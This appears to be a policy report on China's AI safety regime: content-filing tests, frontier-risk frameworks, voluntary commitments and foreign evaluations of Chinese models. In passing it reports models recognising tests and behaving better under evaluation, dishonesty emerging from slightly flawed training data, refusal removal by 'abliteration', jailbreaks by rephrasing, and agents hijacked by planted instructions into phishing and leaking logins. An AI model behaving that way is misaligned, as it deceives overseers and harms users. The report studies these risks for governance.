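A company also may not train on a website or dataset if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy".

The body of the standard requires the 90% rate, while a reference appendix gives the sizes of the question banks and the refusal rates. The standard is recommended, not legally binding, but companies still have good reason to exceed it. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft, reported that provincial regulators often wanted higher scores. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance services, advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least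 97%.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a new chatbot. Reviewers read its answers to 1,000 questions and find one of the 31 risks in 70 answers, so 93% are acceptable. Software checks another 1,000 answers and flags 85, so 91.5% are acceptable. The model refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse, or 96%, so it has passed every test so far.

It then refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 6%. The limit is 5%, and the appendix requires all the expected results for a verdict of "compliant", so the model fails the section on output safety. It would have passed with three fewer of these refusals. The developer now has to make the model more willing to answer ordinary questions without losing more than three of its 288 correct refusals of forbidden questions.

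Under the 2024 document, a company that failed one item could report the failure, explain it, and describe how it planned to meet the requirement. The failure did not automatically end the application, and the regulator then had to decide what to do.

An average can also hide a complete failure on one risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on one risk, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25. A model that answers all 25 unacceptably and everything else acceptably scores 97.5%. That may be tolerable for copyright or rude stereotypes, but a 90% pass mark would make little sense for instructions on making a biological weapon, where one complete answer could be enough.

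### Does publishing the weights trigger the duty?

A company that only releases a model's weights for download probably doesn't have to file under the Interim Measures. The measures don't mention weights, and the duty applies to providing a content-generating service to the mainland public, including through an API. A person who downloads weights runs the model on their own computer, and the developer provides no continuing service. The exemption for research and development also supports this reading. However, the measures also cover services provided through "other means", and a regulator could try to stretch that phrase to include a public download.

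The question rarely arises for a flagship model, since its developer usually also offers an app or an API in China, and that service needs a filing whether or not the developer releases the weights. Another company that downloads the model and hosts it for the Chinese public becomes a provider itself. The measures don't apply to someone who runs it in Brazil for Brazilian users.

One part of the filing test does apply to downloaded copies. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before further processing, so the 90% rate describes the model without a service's output filters. The rate doesn't describe a copy fine-tuned to remove its refusals, and the standard doesn't require a test of how easily refusals can be removed.

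In spring 2026, AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, summarised a paper by the legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University. Liao and Zhang found that China lacked adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread, and they proposed a permanent assessment centre. They thought open models did not yet urgently need regulation, but that a jump in capabilities could change this quickly.

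Others want restrictions to vary by model. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a roundtable held by a court. Basic open models would need only a filing, frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models that bear on national security would in principle stay closed. By August the proposal had not made it into legislation, but the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

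The government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights without a new law. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that it could do so by legal or other means, so officials evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. One possible reason is that Chinese developers are behind American ones. Officials may expect American companies to encounter new dangers first, which would give Beijing time to block a release. That reasoning resembles UK AISI's idea of preparation time and likewise depends on the lag lasting.

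### What the filing tests leave out

None of the 31 risks is about hacking, biological or chemical weapons, or a model that escapes human control. Some dangerous answers would probably count as "other content prohibited by laws" or as a threat to someone's health. But the test measures only whether the model's answers are acceptable, not whether it could break into a network if given the tools or help a biologist fix a failed experiment.

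The 2024 document did contain one sentence on such dangers. It told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these dangers, and the later draft of the national standard omitted the sentence.

For technical security, the standard requires developers to check their software for vulnerabilities, look for hidden backdoors in the model and monitor for malicious inputs. These requirements mostly protect the model and its users from attackers and wouldn't reveal much about the harm an attacker could do with the model.

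The question banks are also a weak test of safeguards. According to Bit Wise, the draft standard did not require red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A model could refuse a direct question and still answer when a user rephrased it as academic research. Input filters provide a second defence, but only for hosted services.

Neo Research found in June 2026 that Chinese models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use can pass before launch and still cause problems afterwards, which weakens any system that relies mainly on pre-launch testing.

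### Broader frameworks and state benchmarks

Official guidance already covers more than the filing tests do. In September 2025 TC260 released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an update of the 2024 version. It classifies risks more finely and adds principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the framework about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. They also note that many of China's leading technical organisations contributed, along with companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, which makes the document a fair guide to expert opinion in China.

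The framework is guidance and does not add a test to the filing. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this as typical of the CAC's current approach, in which it has been slow to issue new binding rules and works through TC260's documents. Version 3.0 was in circulation by November 2026, when the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cited it.

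The conference report, whose contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and several state institutes, goes further than the filing rules. It recommends tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. A regulator that wanted to add such tests to the filing would have some domestic support.

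TC260 would be the natural body to write them. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhou told its first meeting that the group should anticipate frontier risks, and suggested that countries explore recognising one another's evaluation results. The priorities TC260 published in April were more immediate and included AI agents, humanlike chatbots, guardrails and data security. They had no separate item for tests of biological or cyber capabilities.

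The industry ministry is also building a benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that one of the ministry's research centres was recruiting companies and experts for it. The benchmark will score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and will cover 31 risks in five categories. The national standard, which the same centre helped to draft, also has 31 risks in five categories, so the two lists are probably the same or nearly so. The benchmark adds stress tests and attempts to jailbreak the model, which would fill one gap in the filing tests, but none of the six areas it scores is about dangerous capabilities.

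CAICT, a state think tank under the same ministry, has the longer record of testing. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024 and works with an industry alliance that also collects companies' voluntary safety commitments. In July 2025 it graded 15 models from three developers: two from DeepSeek, nine of Alibaba's Qwen models and four of Z.ai's GLM models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) gives the results:

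| CAICT's grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models were therefore at medium or high risk. CAICT was assessing the safety of models as coding tools, so the grades don't establish whether a model can help build a weapon. The results do show that a state institute was willing to give Chinese models poor marks.

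CAICT also found that one reasoning model released in 2025 had a rate of harmful output that rose by 200% when testers tried to induce it. CAICT didn't name the model, and it anonymises most of its results, which makes them hard for a customer or a foreign evaluator to use. In a joint test with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, CAICT found sensitive material in 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes. A check of only the final answer could miss such material.

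In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, with a new section on frontier safety that covers self-awareness in models, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these topics, and according to AI Safety in China it was unclear when the rest would follow. Companies register themselves for each round. CAICT planned to run the 2026 round in June and July and then issue certificates, a schedule not specifically tied to developers' model launches.

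### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a large state-backed research institute, has published the most detailed Chinese work on frontier risks. It wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI. The framework resembles the safety frameworks of Western developers but isn't tied to one company. DeepSeek's December 2026 risk policy draws on the framework's red lines.

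A red line in this framework is an outcome that nobody should accept, such as a major attack on critical infrastructure. A yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to such an outcome. The lines divide models into three zones. Developers can deploy green-zone models routinely but should keep monitoring them. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Developers should suspend development or deployment of red-zone models until the risk has been reduced.

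To place a model, evaluators consider three things:

- The deployment environment is where and how people use the model, including what it has access to and who supervises it.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause the harm, such as a criminal group or the model itself.
- The enabling capability is the skill that would make the harm possible.

A model that can write working attack code poses limited danger inside a company's sealed test network, with staff watching. The same model is more dangerous when a criminal group has it with internet access and no monitoring, because the users and the setting have changed. This approach to risk is sensible, but it makes the final grade depend on judgments about users and settings that no benchmark can measure.

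Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the method to 18 models, eight Chinese and ten Western. The models ranged from a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to closed models such as Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini. For some of the tests, the lab used Inspect, UK AISI's free evaluation software.

| Risk area | Result in report 1.0, July 2025 |
|---|---|
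| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
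| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

No model crossed a red line. The biological and chemical results were the least reassuring, because the laboratory could not show that most models were below the warning level. In these areas, it tested whether models could find mistakes in laboratory protocols, what they knew about hazardous substances, and whether they refused to share that knowledge. The laboratory said that a firmer conclusion would need more detailed study of how an attack might happen. It also found that newer models had gradually lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

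Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, reports tests of 13 models. Eight came from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Z.ai, Tencent and Alibaba, and the other five were American. The first report included two DeepSeek models, but this one included none. The update covered five of the seven areas and left out biological and chemical risks, where the first report's findings had been least certain.

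In cyber offence, models quickly solved easy and medium capture-the-flag puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They often succeeded at the first attempt or not at all, because they were bad at recovering from errors. The team also expanded its set of simulated attack environments to 32.

The team found that models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when as few as 1% to 5% of their training examples were flawed. Reducing the share of bad examples brought small improvements. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on a slightly contaminated dataset could therefore make it less honest by accident.

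Among other countermeasures, one training method reduced the shift in models' opinions under manipulation by up to 62%. But safety reminders in an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection when the agent learned bad behavior from its own memory or reused unsafe tools.

Both reports covered models that were already available, so they could not have delayed a launch. They also date quickly. Liu and colleagues tested Z.ai's GLM-4.7, and by August Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3. Other Chinese institutes work on similar tests. For example, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a frontier-risk benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. China has no single state body that does what UK AISI does, but it presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions, as its counterpart.

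### A framework for open weights

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have since produced version 2.0 of their framework, and in November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai added a companion for open models. Many of the original procedures assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use or withdraw a model, so in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) go through the framework stage by stage and look for alternatives that still work after a model is published.

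Their main conclusion is that pre-release tests should trigger action earlier for open models. A hosted service's safeguards absorb some of the risk, so an open model with the same dangerous skill needs a wider safety margin. The framework also adds a fourth factor, societal resilience, to the three above. For instance, a hacking skill is less dangerous if defenders can fix weaknesses quickly.

In their framework, Tse and colleagues expect mostly well-resourced actors to misuse the largest open models, because running and fine-tuning them takes expertise and a lot of computing power. This is true of someone who starts from the raw weights, but a single capable group could remove the safeguards and offer the altered model to others. Tse and colleagues also warn that altered copies spread.

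It also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes the risk worse than closed release does. The evidence may be thin, but nobody can recall the copies of an open model that starts to behave dangerously. Tse and colleagues say they will add the risk if the evidence changes.

The framework is voluntary and leaves open when a developer should withhold weights. It is important partly because of who wrote it. Z.ai publishes some of the strongest open models in China and has now endorsed the view that open models need stricter testing before release than closed ones.

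## Voluntary commitments and how far they have been kept

Seventeen Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI safety commitments in December 2024. Only three Chinese companies have joined the earlier international set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They are Z.ai (then Zhipu), MiniMax and a smaller developer, 01.AI. Each Seoul signer promised to publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. By the end of 2025, 12 of the 17 signers from other countries had published one, but none of the three Chinese signers had.

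### What the Seoul signers promised

The copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs. Each company promises to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models come to them;
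- decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy the model at all;
- give named people the responsibility and resources to carry this out;
- tell the public how it is keeping these promises, and share details too sensitive to publish with trusted bodies such as its home government;
- explain how outsiders take part in assessing its models and its framework, "if at all".

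The deadline for the framework was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

OpenAI's framework, for instance, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, which are quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model reaches "High" if it could give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before it deploys the model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development. A developer of open weights could use the same thresholds but could not count filters or account bans among its safeguards.

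The Seoul promises on outside testing are weak. Signers affirm "internal and external red-teaming" as a current best practice, but the paragraph on risk assessment mentions outside evaluators only "as appropriate". A company could satisfy the last promise in the list by saying that it involves no outsiders.

The signers did not promise to accept testing by foreign governments. The only official evaluators the text mentions are a company's home government, defined by where the company is headquartered, and other bodies that government considers appropriate. Zhipu's home government is China's, so Zhipu could keep every promise without giving UK AISI or CAISI any access. OpenAI could likewise keep its promises without giving a Chinese institute access.

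A company could also try to avoid the commitments through their definition of frontier AI, which covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Read literally, that would exempt any developer a few months behind, including most Chinese ones. But on that reading, Zhipu's signature in 2024 would have committed it to almost nothing, and companies well behind the leaders, such as South Korea's Naver and Canada's Cohere, published frameworks anyway.

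The text says little about open models. It tells companies to protect "unreleased model weights" from theft but has no separate rule for publishing them. Publishing weights is surely a form of deployment, so the promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks should apply, but each company must decide how much stricter its thresholds need to be for open models. The text also provides for no inspector or penalty, so in practice outsiders judge compliance by whether a company has published a framework and whether they find it convincing.

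### Why only Zhipu signed in Seoul

The UK government announced 16 signers on 21 May 2024 and stressed that they included a Chinese company, Zhipu, which was the only one to sign. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit because they considered Chinese support critical. He adds that the companies that stayed away did not necessarily lack interest, but he doesn't say what stopped them. None of them appears to have explained it publicly.

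Singer describes a pattern that may be part of the answer. China often launches a domestic version of an idea before or alongside an international one, because a policy has more legitimacy at home if it has Chinese roots. For instance, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023. The Seoul commitments had no Chinese counterpart in May 2024, so a cautious company had a reason to wait.

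If that explanation were right, more companies would have joined once a Chinese version existed, and a few did. On 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments together with the American companies Nvidia and Magic, as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page lists no later signatories. DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot and StepFun have therefore still not signed, and the lack of a domestic version can no longer be the reason.

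### The Chinese industry commitments

CAICT, the think tank of China's industry ministry, announced the domestic version, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, in December 2024. The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that the ministry guides, led the effort. DeepSeek was among the 17 signers. Singer counts 16 that had not made such commitments before, so the other was evidently Zhipu, which had signed in Seoul.

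Singer found similar promises in the two documents, sometimes in identical words, and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The table is based on his comparison and the Seoul text.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | Yes, to identify severe threats |
| Openness about models | Public reports on capabilities and limitations | Similar promise |
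| Responsibility inside the company | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | Organisational structures for security |
| Safety research | Priority for research on societal risks | More basic research on the risks of large models |
| Use of AI for global challenges | Yes | Yes |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Cybersecurity, mainly to protect unreleased weights | More comprehensive requirements |
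| Open-source models | No separate clause | Appropriate safety measures |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Required, with examples | No equivalent |
| Action when a model reaches a threshold | Set in advance, up to not deploying the model | No equivalent |

The Chinese text is stronger on open source, which matters a good deal because Chinese developers publish so many model weights. But "appropriate" measures could mean anything from a warning in the licence to withholding the model.

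The missing thresholds are a bigger loss. Without them, a company can find a severe threat in testing, describe it accurately to the public and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments. The Seoul commitments would at least require it to say beforehand which result would stop a release. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to signal support for AI.

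The commitments also do little for outside evaluators. Singer's comparison of the documents mentions no role for foreign testers and no procedure for checking whether signers comply. CAICT's own testing programme is the closest thing to a check. According to ChinAI, the alliance helps recruit companies for it, but the results are mostly anonymous, so they seldom show which signers did badly.

The commitments may still carry weight, because Chinese industry pledges often stay close to government priorities, and some have turned into law. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance drew up recommendations and a joint pledge that later formed a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, according to Singer. A Chinese signatory may therefore take a vague promise to the industry ministry more seriously than a Western company takes a precise promise that isn't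 made to any particular body. However, the current commitments contain no thresholds that a future law could adopt, which makes the precedent less reassuring.

### Who has published a safety framework

In December 2025, METR listed 12 companies with a published safety framework, none of them Chinese: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. All 12 had signed the commitments in Seoul or joined later.

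METR's companion page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the other eight signers. Six had published no framework: Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, France's Mistral, the American company Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So Western companies broke the promise too. The Chinese signers' record is worse, but there were only three of them, and MiniMax and 01.AI had joined only days before the deadline. Zhipu had had almost nine months, the same as Anthropic or Google.

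Publishing a framework is also a low bar. METR checked the 12 documents for common elements, several of which correspond closely to the Seoul promises:

| Element | Frameworks that include it (of 12) | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
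| Testing that aims to bring out a model's full capability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 | None |

The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all five elements, while Cohere's had only one. A Chinese company that copied the weakest framework would have joined METR's list without promising to stop anything.

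DeepSeek appears to be the first of the nine leading Chinese developers to publish its own framework, the risk policy of 3 December 2026. Ma says the policy sets stricter requirements for releasing DeepSeek's most advanced models. DeepSeek had not signed the Seoul commitment to publish such a framework. The closest that Z.ai, which did sign, has come so far is the voluntary guidance on open-weight models that it wrote with Concordia AI in November 2026.

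Z.ai's lack of its own safety framework is odd because the company has supported safety rules more visibly than its Chinese competitors. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists its founder, Jie Tang, among the initial signers of that public appeal for limits on AI. The company also signed both sets of commitments. Since unwillingness to be associated with safety can't explain the missing framework, a likelier reason is that a company framework, unlike a general appeal, would give outsiders something specific to hold against Z.ai at its next launch.

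### How often the companies publish test results

A company can also keep part of its promise by publishing what it finds. SemiAnalysis's review of the nine leading Chinese developers' 857 releases since 2021 shows how often they do so, and China Economic Review gives the breakdown:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Some disclosure, but no result matching a specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
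| A matching result, published after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| A matching result, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |

(The rows with 13 and 22 releases follow by subtraction from the published totals.)

The nine results available in time are the most relevant to testing before release. They average one per company over more than five years.

The percentages exaggerate the problem in some ways, partly because a small variant counts as much as a flagship. If only 100 of the 857 releases were flagships and every matching result belonged to one of them, 31% of flagships would have a result and 9% would have one by launch, compared with 3.6% and 1.1% of all releases. Those shares would still be poor, but much less so. The period also begins in 2021, well before the Seoul commitments and before many developers had any settled practice of testing for severe risks.

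A larger gap is that the data do not capture private tests. Many of the 813 releases without a disclosure may have a test report on file with the Chinese regulator, though mostly about forbidden content. A company could also have tested privately for hacking or biological risks, since the Seoul text allows it to withhold details that would be dangerous to publish. It should still publish an account of its procedure, but in most cases there is no sign of one.

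The count can't establish whether Chinese developers publish less than American ones, because it covers only Chinese companies and there seems to be no equivalent figure for Western releases. American developers also release minor versions and small models, many of which would probably fail the same test. A fair comparison would take each company's flagship models since May 2024 and check whether a result was published at launch.

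### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The best available comparison of Chinese and Western companies is the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each domain from A to F, and the final scores are averages of their grades on the American scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

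The table shows the three Chinese companies beside the two Western ones with the lowest scores, and Anthropic, which came first.

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | xAI | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D- | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | F | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | D | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | F | D+ |
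| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | F | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D | D- | B+ |
| **Overall grade** | **D-** | **D-** | **F** | **F** | **F** | **C+** |
| **Overall score** | **0.88** | **0.87** | **0.47** | **0.65** | **0.33** | **2.66** |

Risk assessment is the domain closest to pre-release testing. Its indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, independent review of those tests, and outside testing before deployment. All three Chinese companies and Mistral failed it, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+. The grades separate those three American companies from nearly all the others, including Meta, which ranked fourth overall but got a D+ in this domain.

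The Chinese companies did best on current harms, a domain that includes standard safety benchmarks, privacy and watermarks. Z.ai and Alibaba beat xAI, Mistral and Meta (which got a D-). This fits the Chinese filing system's focus on harmful answers. The institute says the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect regulation at home rather than independent leadership on safety. It calls their strategy for highly advanced AI, which is to rely on government guidance, "complete passivity".

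People in the industry describe something similar. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a large AI conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and not as a research priority of their own. Several people told its researchers that American limits on computing power make this worse by leaving less for testing. That is plausible for tests that need a lot of computing power, such as long simulated cyber attacks on a model with trillions of parameters, but it hardly justifies failing to write down a threshold or a whistleblowing policy, which requires no such resources.

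The grades have weaknesses. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential. The index also rewards disclosure, so it may penalise a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing. Some indicators measure agreement with the institute's own position. The information-sharing domain, for example, includes whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Small differences in score probably mean little, so Z.ai's 0.88 and xAI's 0.65 do not show that Z.ai is safer. These weaknesses are much less likely to explain the larger gap between Z.ai and Anthropic.

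High-ranking companies do not necessarily keep their promises either. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In Seoul they had promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, regardless of what others did. This retreat is easier to defend when Chinese developers have not published thresholds, because an American company can point to rivals that have promised less.

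The grades also predate some improvements, such as DeepSeek's policy, which came six months after the evidence cutoff. The trend before June was downward, however. Since the winter 2025 edition, Z.ai had fallen from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba had stayed at D-. The index also covers only three of the nine Chinese developers and omits Moonshot, whose model now leads the Chinese field.

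### The Paris Call of November 2026

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security gave Chinese companies another chance to sign an international declaration, but none appears in either published list. The call came out of a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and left out Sakana AI.

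Neither list contains a Chinese company. Stanciuc (2026) also notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the Chinese and American governments had not signed, and neither had Google or Meta. Since major American signatures are missing too, the lack of Chinese ones is weak evidence that reluctance is particular to China. It is also unclear which Chinese companies, if any, the French government invited.

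On outside testing, the text goes a little further than the Seoul commitments. Developers promise to support evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators", whereas in Seoul they agreed only to consider the results of such evaluations and explain their practice. But the promise applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer with no existing arrangement could reasonably claim that it has nothing to change. The clause doesn't require evaluation before release or explicitly allow foreign evaluators.

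The signers also commit to safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a common format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, outsiders could see which tests a company ran on which model. The lack of this information makes the SemiAnalysis count hard to interpret. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it sets no shared limits on risk.

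The declaration acknowledges that people can strip safeguards from open models, including by "abliteration", a way of editing the weights so that a model stops refusing requests. Signers agree that this risk needs attention and that open models have benefits worth preserving, but they do not say what a developer should do before publishing weights. They also promise to be able to shut models down, but only for operations "within their control", which excludes every downloaded copy.

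These terms would not be hard for a Chinese developer to accept. The declaration was still open to new signers after the meeting, and DeepSeek's new policy already covers the removal of server-side safeguards in more detail than the Paris text does. But signing would not oblige DeepSeek to send a model to London or Washington before release.

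## Tests of Chinese models by foreign government institutes

Since September 2025, foreign government institutes have published tests of at least eight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. CAISI has run the most tests, sometimes with UK AISI. The weights were already public when the results came out, except for Kimi K3, which CAISI and UK AISI assessed in July 2026, after Moonshot had opened its API but four days before the weights were due. No known public record shows a Chinese developer giving a foreign institute access to a model before its release.

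### How an institute tests a model without its developer

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) documents the usual procedure in some detail:

1. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It did not use Z.ai's API or any other company's.
2. It applied the settings Z.ai recommends, including maximum reasoning effort. It also had to choose a number format, and picked the one with 8 bits per weight over the one with 16 because Z.ai seemed to serve the 8-bit version to its own customers.
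3. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on the science test GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026. A mismatch would have pointed to a mistake in the set-up, or to damage from the smaller format.
4. It ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 and compared the results with those of other models.
5. It published the results.

Before a model's weights are released, an institute can test the hosted model through an API. The test questions then pass through servers the institute doesn't control, which could expose private benchmarks.

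Either way, the developer can't choose the tests or delay the results. The computing can be cheap too. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one run of its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, although it used other hosts for GLM-5.2 and may have paid a different price.

EU agencies were evaluating Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure by October 2026, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). In a published independent safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, academic researchers found that the model refused far fewer weapons-related requests than American models of similar ability.

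### What the institute does without

An outside tester lacks the developer's knowledge of how to run the model. Japan's AI Safety Institute ran into this problem in October 2026 when it tested Z.ai's new GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, while the older GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

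The institute found from the logs that on 32 of the 41 tasks GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that marks the answers. It then changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, and GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37. If the institute had trusted its first result, it would have told network defenders that the more dangerous model was the weaker one. Someone at Z.ai would probably have recognised the fault quickly.

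Good public documentation can partly replace that kind of help. CAISI used a prompt format from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower.

Mistakes like these usually make a model look weaker than it is. A high score from an outside test is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model has a skill, while a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks it. Users of an open-weight model can also keep trying new tools and settings long after the institute has finished testing.

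The institute also has no agreed channel for getting faults in a Chinese model fixed. It can publish its findings, but it can't be sure that the developer will read them. Anthropic and OpenAI do have such a channel, because they give UK AISI and CAISI deep access to their systems and work with them to strengthen safeguards, according to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary.

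### The first reports, on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results:

- The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
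- One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. (By the time of V4 Pro, DeepSeek was the cheaper option on most of the benchmarks CAISI compared.)
- Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. In the simulation, these hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details.
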